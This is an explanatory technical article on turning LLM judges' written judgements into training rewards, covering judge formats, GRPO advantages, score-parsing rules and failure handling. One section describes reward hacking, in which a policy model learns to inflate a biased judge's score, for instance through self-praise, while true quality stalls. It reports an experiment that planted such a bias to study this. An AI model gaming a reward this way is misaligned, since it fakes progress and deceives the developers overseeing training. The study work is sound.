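# Extracting numerical scores from LLM judges' written judgements, and how reliable the resulting reward is

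## What an LLM judge is and how its judgement becomes a reward

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to assess another model's responses. It receives a question and one or more responses, usually writes some reasoning, and then states a score or names a winner. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model called the policy produces responses, receives a number for each as its reward, and shifts towards responses that earn higher numbers. Everything the judge writes is its judgement, and the part that states the score or winner is the verdict. A training algorithm cannot work with prose, so a piece of code called the parser has to find the verdict and convert it to a number.

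### Judge settings

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The reply must start with step-by-step reasoning, followed by a line that begins with "Score:". In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two responses, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also describes a mixed form, in which the judge sees both responses together but gives each its own score.

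The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging depends partly on how many calls each needs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Four responses make 6 pairs, and sixteen make 120. Pointwise judging needs only one call per response, but it can miss small differences, and absolute scores are likely to change more than comparisons do when a developer replaces the judge model. Pairwise results can depend on the order in which the answers appear. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent results in only 65.0% of cases. They addressed this by judging each pair in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer won both times, which doubles the number of calls.

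Pairwise and pointwise judging agreed with people at similar rates. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of first-turn votes in both settings, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% for pairwise judging, 60% for pointwise judging and 63% among the experts. The models are from 2023, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two settings than for estimating how good a current judge is.

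A pairwise verdict is a label that someone has to convert into a number. In one procedure from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 350 prompts, with the two answers shown in both orders. A win counted as 10, a tie as 5 and a loss as 0, and a "significant" win or loss was counted three times. The model's score was the average.

Either setting can include a reference answer for the judge to read alongside the response. This helps most when the judge might not know the right answer or might fail to use it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each in two orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem first cut this to 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and the judging prompt included that solution as a reference,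 the failures fell to 3, a large drop, though from a small sample. In one elementary example, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the answers it was judging.

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which the judge scores the response. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the response names the symptoms that need urgent care and doesn't recommend an unsafe dose. Pointwise and pairwise judging can each use a rubric, a reference, or both. For example, the *Chatbot Arena* procedure was pairwise and used a reference.

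### Why training uses judges at all

A judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on document tasks in which every reward comes from such a check, so a higher reward reflects better work on the task rather than another model's opinion. Most requests to a chatbot can't be checked this way. Zheng and colleagues found it extremely hard to devise rules for open-ended questions without reference answers, and they considered older metrics that compare a response with a reference text, such as ROUGE and BLEU, ineffective for these questions too. An LLM judge can supply the reward instead. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the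 fields to which rubric judges have extended reinforcement learning.

The price is a reward that is only an estimate. Wang, Hao and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum of three terms:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The true reward is what the developers want but cannot observe. Bias is the part of the judge's score that systematically rises or falls with features unrelated to the task, such as length or flattery. Noise is the part that varies from one judgement to the next.

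### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a user asks the policy to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the policy writes three paragraphs. The reward code inserts the question and the response into a judge prompt like the pointwise one above. The judge writes that the explanation of scattered light is correct, that the comparison with water waves suits a child, and that the last paragraph is too long. Its final line reads "Score: 8". The parser extracts the 8, and the code divides it by 10 to get a reward of 0.8. The trainer compares this reward with those of other responses to the same question and adjusts the policy accordingly, though each of these steps can introduce an error.

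| Step | In the example | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Code inserts question, response and criteria | The criteria omit something that matters, or the code cuts off part of the response |
| Judgement | Judge writes its reasoning and "Score: 8" | The judge misses a mistake, favours an irrelevant feature, or would write 7 on a second run |
| Parsing | Code extracts 8 | The code picks up a different number, or none |
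| Conversion to a reward | 8 becomes 0.8 | The code assumes the wrong scale, for example dividing a score out of 5 by 10 |
| Comparison within the group | Trainer sets 0.8 against the other rewards | One wrong reward shifts the standing of the other responses |
| Policy update | The response becomes more or less likely | The policy picks up the feature that misled the judge |

The middle steps take very little code, which makes them easy to overlook. Ding's *Reward Loop*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, gives an example function for a judge. It fills in a prompt template, requests a judgement, and converts the text after the judgement's last blank line to an integer. If the conversion fails, the score is 0. The function samples the judgement at temperature 0.7, so a second run on the same response may produce a different score. It also caps the judgement at 4,096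 tokens, so a long one can end before the verdict.

This function returns 8 for a judgement that ends with a bare "8". It returns 0 for one that ends with "Score: 8", the layout in the sky example, because Python cannot convert that whole line to an integer. The prompt and the parser are each reasonable, but they use different formats. A parse failure, meaning a judgement from which the parser obtains no valid score, therefore gets the same number as the worst possible response.

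### Two extractions that are easy to confuse

Much published reward code contains a step with a name like "extract answer", which may extract either the policy's answer from its response or the judge's verdict from its judgement. For the first job, if a response to a school mathematics problem ends with "so the total is 84 apples", the code extracts 84 and compares it with the known solution.

Ding distinguishes rule-based rewards from generative reward models. A rule-based reward uses string matching to check whether the policy's answer agrees with the correct one, without a judge. With a generative reward model, verl's term for a judge that writes text, the user has to supply a parser for the judge's output. Ding's example function is for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where either method could be used. It passes the problem and the policy's solution to the judge and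 reads only the judge's final number.

Code that misreads the policy's answer may reject a correct "84.0" because the solution file has "84". Code that misreads the judge's verdict assigns the wrong number to an assessment that may be sound, and improving the judge won't fix that error. A pipeline can also read both the answer and the verdict: a judge compares the policy's final answer with the solution, and code then reads the judge's verdict. Here, *parser* means only the code that reads the verdict.

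### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.8 means little to the policy until the trainer has compared it with something. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of n responses, the judge scores each one, and the trainer computes for each response i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

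Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, m is the mean reward of the group, and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

s = √( Σ (rⱼ − m)² / (n − 1) )

The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others sampled for the same prompt, which is one reason GRPO often uses many samples per prompt.

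If four responses receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.65 and the differences from it are 0.15, −0.05, −0.25 and 0.15. The squared differences add up to 0.11, so the standard deviation is √(0.11/3), or about 0.191. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.78, −0.26, −1.31 and 0.78.

Conventions for s differ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) divides by n − 1, as above, and so by default does the standard-deviation function of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. *Dr. MAS* (2026) divides by n, which in the example would give 0.90, −0.30, −1.51 and 0.90. The order stays the same, but every advantage is about 15% larger in magnitude. The difference shrinks in larger groups.

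Because m and s depend on the whole group, an error in one score spreads. Suppose the judgement of the first response ends in a form that the parser cannot read, and the code records a 0:

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0 | −1.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.26 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.31 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1.02 |

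The first response goes from joint best to worst. The second response's text and score are unchanged, but the update now makes it more likely instead of less likely. The third, the weakest of the four, receives almost no penalty. One changed score usually changes all the advantages, but occasionally the shifts in the mean and the spread cancel out. For example, if the second response's score had dropped to 0 instead, the advantages of the first and fourth would have stayed at 0.78.

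Dividing by s also discards information about the size of a difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the advantages show only which reward is higher. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, and so do rewards of 0.8 and 0.1. If all rewards in a group are equal, every distance from the mean is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of another training library, lists the share of such cases as a logged metric. The same trainer lets users switch off the division by s, so that the size of the differences between scores affects the advantages again.

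### Reliability, calibration and reward hacking

A judge is reliable to the extent that it gives the same response the same score when somebody repeats the judging or changes something that should not matter, such as the order of two responses. Running the judge again reveals the noise term in the sum given by Wang, Hao and colleagues, but not the bias, so a judge can be highly reliable and wrong. For example, a judge might add 0.5 on every run to any response that praises its own thoroughness. If the third response in the group above contains such a sentence, its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and its advantage from −1.31 to 0.99. Ten repetitions would all return 0.9. Zheng and colleagues found that three worked examples in the judge prompt raised GPT-4's consistency between orders from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

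Calibration is how well scores or stated probabilities match the quality or frequency they are meant to express. If a judge gives many responses an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be correct. A judge can rank responses well without being calibrated. Suppose experts would score the four responses 8, 6, 4 and 8, and a lenient judge scores them 9, 8, 7 and 9. The order is right, and the GRPO advantages do not change because every score's distance from the mean is halved. But a filter that keeps every response with a reward of at least 0.7 would keep all four instead of two.

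Wang, Zhang and Choi compared several ways of turning GPT-4o's score distributions, the probabilities it assigned to each possible score, into a preference between two responses. On the MT-Bench data, a method based on the expected score and one based on quantiles both reached 83.2% accuracy against human choices, but their mean squared errors were 0.097 and 0.118 respectively. This error is lowest when the stated strength of a preference matches the actual split in human opinion, so the expected-score method represented that split more accurately.

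Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues define it as a pattern over the course of training in which the average bias term grows while the average true reward stays level or falls. They planted a known bias in the judge in eight GRPO runs. In six of them, the judge's score kept climbing while the score without the planted bias stalled or declined. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part. If some responses in a group contain self-praise and the judge rewards it every time, the ordinary update makes self-praise more common in the next group. A judge that makes the same mistake consistently pushes the policy in that direction more steadily than one whose mistakes are random.

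## Asking for a score and parsing it from the text

A judge prompt and a parser can each look sensible but fail when used together, as in the sky example. It is safer to work out three things together: the format, the prompt sentence that asks for it, and the code that reads it.

### Output formats

| Format | Typical verdict | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | `7` | Nothing, though extra text is easy to detect | No room for reasoning, unless the parser reads only the last line |
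| Labelled last line | `Score: 7` | Nothing, though the label marks which number counts | Judges vary the label, for example with bold type |
| Brackets or box | `[[7]]` or `\boxed{7}` | Nothing, though ordinary prose seldom contains these symbols | A response that the judge quotes may contain them too |
| JSON | `{"reasoning": "...", "score": 7}` | Nothing, though malformed output raises an error | One bad character can make the whole judgement unreadable |
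| Constrained decoding | Any of the above | Every complete output fits the format | Needs support in the software that runs the judge, and can force out a score where the judge had none |

Without constrained decoding, a judge may not follow the requested format. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in judges, asked for a single integer in its runs without reasoning and capped each judgement at 16 tokens, enough for "8" or "Score: 8". Some judgements still yielded no valid score. These failures were scores written in words, numbers outside the scale, ranges such as "7 to 8", and judgements that reached the token limit before the score. Scores in words and judgements cut off by the limit together made up over half of the failures for every judge.

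In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to end its MT-Bench judgements with a rating in double brackets, as in "Rating: 5". Double brackets are rare in ordinary prose, so a parser can use them to find the rating anywhere in a long judgement and ignore all other numbers.

The LaTeX command `\boxed{}` has the same advantage, and many models already use it. *Math (natural language)*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for the evaluation toolkit NeMo-Skills, notes that most language models learned in training to box their answers to mathematics problems. Many may continue to do so when the prompt asks for another format, so NVIDIA generally recommends not changing the extraction rule for these benchmarks. That advice concerns answers, but the same models serve as judges, so a format the judge already tends to use will probably fail less often than one the developer has invented.

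JSON, a text format for data with named fields, suits judgements that contain several scores, such as one for each criterion in a rubric. However, the judge has to put its prose inside quotation marks, and if it quotes the response without escaping a quotation mark, the JSON is invalid. Mathematics can also cause errors because JSON gives the backslash a special meaning. An unescaped `\sqrt` in the reasoning makes a standard JSON parser reject the entire judgement, even if the score is valid. An unescaped `\frac` is accepted, but its first two characters are turned into a control character.

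Judges also add text around the JSON. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal proceedings, took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace and passed it to a standard JSON parser. This removes an introduction such as "Here is my assessment:", but it fails if the judge writes two JSON objects, because the extracted text then contains both objects and any text between them. The pipeline did not separately check that the expected fields were present after parsing. Without that check, `{"rating": 7}` parses successfully even if the reward code needs a field called "score".

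### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and chooses among them. For a score from 1 to 10, it might allow only the digits 1 to 9 after `{"score": `. It would then allow a 0 or the closing brace after a 1, and only the closing brace after any other digit.

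The result always fits the format if the judge finishes writing it, but a judgement that reaches its token limit halfway through the reasoning field is still broken JSON. The format also doesn't guarantee that the score is right, and it can hide a problem that free text would have revealed.

Suppose the reward code accidentally sends the judge an empty response. The judge assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "N/A", 0.3 to 7 and 0.1 to 8 at the position where the score belongs. Constrained decoding removes "N/A" and raises the probabilities of 7 and 8 to 0.75 and 0.25. Most runs then produce valid JSON with a score of 7 for an empty response. Including a "cannot judge" value in the format avoids this, provided the reward code has a rule for that value.

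With constrained decoding, a developer can let the judge write freely and constrain only the last line to "Score: " followed by an integer from 1 to 10. The technique doesn't require a structured format such as JSON, though *Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that people often assume it does, because such formats are its most common practical uses.

### Do strict formats harm the judge's reasoning?

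Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2024. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared three ways of getting structured output. The strictest was OpenAI and Google's JSON mode, which the study assumed to be a form of constrained decoding. The second was a prompt that asked for JSON, XML or YAML without enforcing it. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted that answer to the required format.

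More recent measurements show that the loss can be large for weaker models. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 36.2 percentage points for Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by 28.0 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 12.2 points for GPT-4o. XML lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so JSON's braces and quotation marks are unlikely to be the main cause.

The same work compared several ways of enforcing the structure on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 56% with free reasoning, 51% in OpenAI's JSON mode and 40% when only the prompt asked for a detailed JSON structure. Forced function calling, which makes the model reply by filling in a function's parameters, was far worse, reducing GPT-4o-mini to 10%. The model wrote only the parameters, with no reasoning before them, and its median response was 328 tokens long, against 752 for free reasoning. When the models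 reasoned first and formatted afterwards, Haiku recovered 80% of the lost performance and GPT-4o-mini 87%.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separates two ways that structured output could reduce a model's accuracy. The request for structure makes the model reason and format in the same output, and constrained decoding also removes tokens the model might have chosen. For most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, structured output was less accurate than free text with or without constrained decoding, so the request alone was enough to reduce accuracy. Letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the loss, and recent closed-weight models lost almost nothing.

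*Constrained Decoding*, published in October 2026, seems to contradict this. It reports that constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format matched. It argues on theoretical grounds that if the prompt already asks for exactly what the constraint allows, the constraint removes only invalid outputs.

Much of the disagreement comes from the papers comparing different things. *The Format Tax* compares structured output with free text, while *Constrained Decoding* compares enforced with unenforced output in the same format. *Constrained Decoding* agrees that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text. If a developer has already settled on JSON, enforcing it should not hurt and may help. If the developer is still deciding where the judge should reason, both papers favour free text.

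These experiments measured how well models solved problems, so the losses may be larger or smaller when a model judges someone else's solution. The cautious choice is a free-text judgement that ends with a short verdict in a fixed format, which adds only a few tokens. A developer who wants all the reasoning in a JSON field can run the judge both ways on a few hundred responses of known quality and compare the scores.

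### Score before or after the explanation

A language model writes from left to right, so a score at the start cannot depend on the explanation that follows. The explanation may still help a human reader, but it can only justify a score the judge has already written. In JSON, the reasoning field must likewise come before the score field to affect the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, uses this order on a smaller scale by having its judge write down the answer the model gave before deciding whether it is correct.

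Reasoning first does not always produce a better verdict, though. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, could decide whether a solution was correct by comparing it with a reference. In one setting, the judge had 10 tokens to give a one-word verdict. In the other, it had 8,192 tokens to reason step by step and then put its verdict in a box. Thirteen of the judges could work in both settings.

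On mathematics, the short verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of school problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned first. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps but a wrong final answer, where it followed the argument and accepted the conclusion. On general tasks, reasoning first helped 8 of the 13 judges. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

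The reference answer partly explains this result, because a judge that only has to check whether two final numbers match has little to reason about. The case for reasoning before scoring is stronger for open-ended responses, which can't be checked this way. However, Laddha and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, and did not test an explanation written after the score.

Reasoning first also puts the verdict at the end, where a token limit can cut it off. In the 10-token setting, Laddha and colleagues could not use models that always reason before they reply, because the reasoning used all 10 tokens before any verdict appeared. The limit therefore has to leave room for the longest judgement the developer expects, plus the verdict. Reasoning can also change the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores, which matters if the reward uses them.

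### Simple parser rules

Suppose a judge scores a response from 1 to 10 and writes:

`Covers 3 of 5 points. Style 4/10. **Score:** 7/10`

A person can see at once that the score is 7. The asterisks are Markdown, a simple markup language in which a pair of asterisks on each side makes text bold. Common parser rules give five different results:

| Rule | How the parser applies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
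| First integer | Takes the first run of digits | 3 |
| Last integer | Takes the last run of digits | 10 |
| Strict label | Looks for "Score:", then optional spaces, then digits | No score |
| Tolerant label | Looks for "Score:", then any spaces or asterisks, then digits | 7 |
| Last line as integer | Converts the entire last line | Error |

Taking the first integer works when the output is a bare number but rarely otherwise, since reasoning usually mentions other numbers before the verdict. Taking the last integer is more plausible when the score comes at the end, but if the judge writes scores in the form "7/10", this rule reads every score as 10. A range check doesn't catch the error because it only rejects numbers outside the scale, such as 12, and 10 is a valid score.

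As a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, the strict label would be `Score:\s*(\d+)`, where `\s*` allows any amount of space and `\d+` stands for one or more digits. It fails on the example because two asterisks come between the colon and the space. The tolerant version, `Score:[\s*]*(\d+)`, allows spaces and asterisks in any order.

A more tolerant pattern can extract the wrong number. A developer might replace everything between the label and the digits with `\W*`, which matches any characters other than letters, digits and underscores. The parser then also accepts "Score = 7" and "Score: [7]". But if the judge writes "Score (1-10): 7", the parser takes the 1 as the score. The narrower pattern would have found no score there, which is easier to notice than a wrong one.

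The pattern for the digits can also cause errors. *Inside the Unfair Judge* looks for a number from 1 to 10 immediately after "Score:". A developer could write this range as `([1-9]|10)`, meaning a digit from 1 to 9 or else 10. Many programming languages try the alternatives from left to right, so they match the 1 in "10" and stop, which turns the highest score into the lowest. Requiring the number to end where the match ends fixes this, but "7.5" still becomes 7 because the decimal point counts as the end of the number. If the prompt allows decimals, the pattern has to include them. Otherwise, the parser should reject "7.5" instead of shortening it.

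The last rule in the table comes from one of Ding's examples in verl's documentation. The reward function sends a request to a judge, removes spaces and line breaks from the ends of the reply, splits it into lines, and converts the last line to an integer. This works when the last line is "7", but "7/10", "7.0" and "**7**" each cause an error that the function doesn't catch. The function also doesn't check the score's range, so a last line of "700" becomes a reward of 700.

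Ding's other example looks almost the same but reads all the text after the last blank line. If a judgement ends with a sentence and, directly below it, a line containing only "7", the last-line version returns 7, while this version tries to convert the sentence and the number together, fails, and returns 0. A developer who swaps one version for the other without changing the prompt can turn good scores into zeros.

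If a label appears more than once, the parser should usually take the last match, because a judge may write one score and then revise it. A stricter rule is to require the label to start the last line. This would reject the worked example, where the label follows other text on the same line, so the prompt should then explicitly require a separate line for the label and score.

### Cascades

A cascade tries several patterns in a fixed order, starting with the most specific. Laddha and colleagues use one for scores from 1 to 5. It looks for:

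1. the last boxed number, written as `\boxed{N}` or `\boxed{N/M}`, where M is the top of the scale
2. the last number in bold, `**N**`
3. the last number in double brackets, `[[N]]`
4. a label such as "score: N" or "rating: N", or the phrase "N out of M"
5. the last integer from 1 to M that stands on its own

The parser returns the first match within the range. If all five steps fail, it returns no score, and the researchers exclude that judgement from their comparison. A related parser for judgements with four scores also accepts lists such as "3,2,2,3" and named values such as "coherence=4".

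The cascade can read many formats, which is useful when one program has to handle 16 different judges. But each extra pattern adds another way to read the wrong number. If M is 10, none of the first three steps matches the worked example. Step 4 returns 7 if its pattern allows the asterisks. Otherwise, step 5 takes the last integer and returns 10.

With M set to 5, as in the original cascade, the parser cannot return 7 because it is out of range. Step 5 then searches for the last integer from 1 to 5 and finds the 4 in "Style 4/10". The judge used the wrong scale, so this should have counted as a failure, but the parser returns the style score, which looks valid. A safer parser would stop when it finds a labelled score outside the range.

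The order of the steps can also cause errors. If a judge writes "The response concludes that x = \boxed{4}, which is wrong. Score: 1", step 1 finds the boxed 4 and the parser never gets to the "Score:" label, so it returns the policy's wrong answer as the score. This happens only when the boxed answer is within the score range (an 84 would be harmless), so the error is easy to miss in a quick check.

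For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", Laddha and colleagues use a similar cascade with six levels. It looks first for a boxed verdict, then for bold type, labels such as "verdict:", replies that begin with one of the two words, and typical sentences such as "the solution is ...". The sixth level takes the last occurrence of either word. It must not match the "correct" inside "incorrect", and it would still count "not correct" as "correct".

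If a level matches more than once, the parser uses the last match, since the judge's last statement is its final verdict. But a match at a higher level overrides a later match at a lower one. For example, if a judge writes "The method is \*\*CORRECT\*\*, but the total is wrong. Verdict: INCORRECT", the parser wrongly returns "correct", because the bold word matches at a higher level than the label.

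*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes the underlying problem, which is that a fixed extraction rule for multiple-choice answers cannot distinguish the option a model has chosen from one it only mentions while reasoning. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, its collection of training environments, advises developers to check every extracted value against the set of allowed answers, because an overly broad pattern can otherwise turn ordinary prose into a prediction. This check is useful, but less so when the allowed values are small integers that also appear in ordinary prose, as the worked example shows.

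When the score is used as a reward, there is a good case for leaving out the final catch-all step, because missing scores are easy to count and inspect, while a wrong score is hard to tell from a correct one. Recording which step produced each score also helps. If the share from the catch-all step rises from 1% to 10% after a change to the judge, the judge's output format has probably changed, even though the parser still returns a number every time.

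### How much a small parsing error can matter

In December 2025, NVIDIA fixed a parser in NeMo-Skills that looked for the label "Judgement:" in the judge's text but missed it when it was in bold. Measured accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, rose from 5.70% to 10.24% on the same responses. The old parser had missed about 44% of the answers that the new one counted as correct.

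*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, shows how the size of such an error can depend on the model, though its comparison concerns answers rather than verdicts. Three models answered the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, giving 1,200 responses. Each prompt asked for the final answer in the form "the answer is X". A person marked whether each answer matched the correct one, and the researchers compared these marks with the results from a set of regular expressions and with the average verdict of three LLM judges.

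These are some of the measured accuracies, in percent. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Benchmark and model | Regular expressions | LLM judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92.33 | 92 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 | 93 |
| MMLU, Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On GSM8K, the regular expressions missed more than a third of Llama's correct answers. The report attributes such misses in general mostly to bold, italic or boxed text. On MMLU, the regular expressions put Gemma slightly ahead of Qwen, while the person put Qwen five points ahead. Gemma had followed the requested format more closely. When a model does that, regular expressions can be the better method. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they matched the person's judgement on every Gemma response,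 while the LLM judges gave Gemma 61% instead of 59%.

A benchmark has to handle many models that format their answers differently, but a reward pipeline usually has one judge, so a developer can fit the parser to it. Gaps as large as those on GSM8K should therefore be avoidable. The NeMo-Skills case shows that they can still occur with verdicts if nobody has looked at the judge's output.

### A second model as the parser

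Instead of writing more patterns, a developer can ask another language model to read the judgement and return the score. This model can handle "seven out of ten", asterisks in unexpected places, and a score that the judge later revises. But it adds a model call for each judgement and makes its own mistakes. Its output also needs a parser. In the EuroLLM comparison, for example, the LLM judges had to reply "Answer: True" or "Answer: False", and code then had to read the reply.

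The second model may copy the wrong number or supply one where the judgement has none. If it sees the original question and response, it could also disagree with the judge and return its own score instead. The simplest protection is to show it only the judgement and ask what score the judge gave.

MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure features in medical images, uses several such protections, described in its *LLM-judge output parsing*. It also deals with answers rather than verdicts, but a reward pipeline could use the same method. Its regular expression accepts an answer only between two specific tags, and it rejected 23.0% of the responses on tumour measurements and 26.2% of those on angles and distances. The developers then had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, read every response.

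This model never sees the image or the correct answer. It has to quote the sentence in the response that contains the response's answer. Code checks that the quotation occurs in the response and takes the digits from the quotation, so an invented number cannot enter the results. If the regular expression has already found an answer, that answer is kept. For tumour measurements, the share of readable responses rose from 77.0% to 89.7%, and for Llama-3.2-11B it rose from 14.5% to 97.9%.

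A matching quotation proves that the number is in the text, but not that it is the right one, so "Style 4/10" in the worked example would pass the check. Giving the regular expression priority is reasonable for MedVision because its strict pattern will rarely match the wrong number. With a last-integer rule, the same policy would keep the incorrect 10. MedVision also records how often the second model agrees with the regular expression on responses that both can read, which gives a running estimate of reliability without extra work.

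Extracting scores with a strict pattern, and using a second model only when the pattern finds no match, is often cheaper and more accurate than using the second model for every judgement. Suppose the pattern extracts the correct score from 97% of judgements and finds no match in the other 3%, and the second model gets 2% of scores wrong. Using the second model only for the unmatched judgements makes 0.06% of all scores wrong, compared with 2% if it handles every judgement.

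Results can also change between runs. MedVision warns that its second model's output is not reproducible, even when the model always chooses the most probable token and runs on identical hardware, because of small numerical differences in the software. The developers therefore advise treating the saved outputs as the official record. They also mark each output with a fingerprint of the prompt and token limit used to produce it, so nobody can mix results from two versions by accident.

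### Testing the parser

To test the parser, a developer collects a random sample of judgements from the judge the pipeline will use, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit, and saves the complete text. A person then writes down the score given in each judgement, or "none", without seeing the parser's result. They should ignore whether the score is fair, because the test is of the parser, not the judge.

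The comparison should count missing scores and wrong scores separately. If 300 randomly chosen judgements contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n for n judgements without an error. With GRPO groups of eight, even a 1% error rate leaves about 7.7% of groups with at least one wrong or missing score, which can distort the whole group's advantages.

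A random sample will contain few rare formats, so the developer should add judgements in which errors are more likely, such as the longest ones, those with the highest and lowest scores, and those on which a strict and a tolerant parser disagree. The estimate of the error rate should exclude these additions, since the developer chose them because they looked difficult.

Some awkward cases are worth writing by hand. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the list could include these:

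| End of the judgement | Correct result | Error that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| `**Score:** 7/10` | 7 | The parser can't handle bold type, or reads the scale |
| `__Score:__ 7` | 7 | The parser knows only one of Markdown's two ways to write bold |
| `Score: 10` | 10 | The parser stops after the first digit |
| `Score (1-10): 7` | 7 | The parser reads the scale before the score |
| `Score: 7.5` | None | The parser silently drops the decimal |
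| `Score: 7-8` | None | The parser takes one end of a range |
| `Score: 12` | None | The parser has no range check, or reads only the 1 |
| `Score: 7. A 9 would need sources.` | 7 | The parser takes the last number |
| `The response claims "Score: 10". Score: 3` | 3 | The parser reads a quotation from the response |
| `Covers 3 of 5 points. Style 4/10.` | None | The parser invents a score for a judgement that ended early |

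The correct results may differ for another design. For example, a developer might decide to accept decimals. It is important to make that decision before the training run and to keep the test next to the parser, so that the test runs again after every code change.

The developer also needs a new sample of judgements whenever the judge model changes, because the old ones show only how the old judge wrote. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how much parsing failure rates can vary between models, again for answers rather than verdicts. On one set of school science questions, regular expressions failed to read 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 0.1% from the 22-billion-parameter version. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the failure rate also varied by question type, at 5.2% on easy science questions and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro. A change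 to the judge prompt or a new kind of task is therefore also a reason to label another sample.

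## What to do when no score can be read

Even a parser that has passed its tests will fail to read some judgements. The pipeline then needs a rule for what to record in place of the score, and that rule should depend on why the score couldn't be read.

### Kinds of failure

| What happened | What the pipeline receives | How code can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | No judgement, and perhaps an error message | An error status or a timeout |
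| Refusal | A judgement in which the judge declines to assess the response | A refusal flag from the provider, or typical wording |
| Truncated judgement | Reasoning that stops before the verdict | The provider reports that the judge reached its token limit |
| Out-of-range number | A readable number that isn't on the scale | A range check |
| Unreadable verdict | A complete judgement in which the parser finds no score | None of the other checks applies |

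A failed call leaves nothing to parse, so it isn't a parse failure. The other four are.

The code should check that the call succeeded before it looks for a score, because a tolerant parser may extract one from an error message. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes an extreme case, though it involved calls to the evaluated model rather than to a judge. The benchmark SecEval limited output to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The benchmark's code searched the error messages for answer letters, a few of which happened to match the correct answers, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, accuracy was 81.4%. The judge-calling code in NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* checks the status first, so login problems are logged as login problems rather than malformed output.

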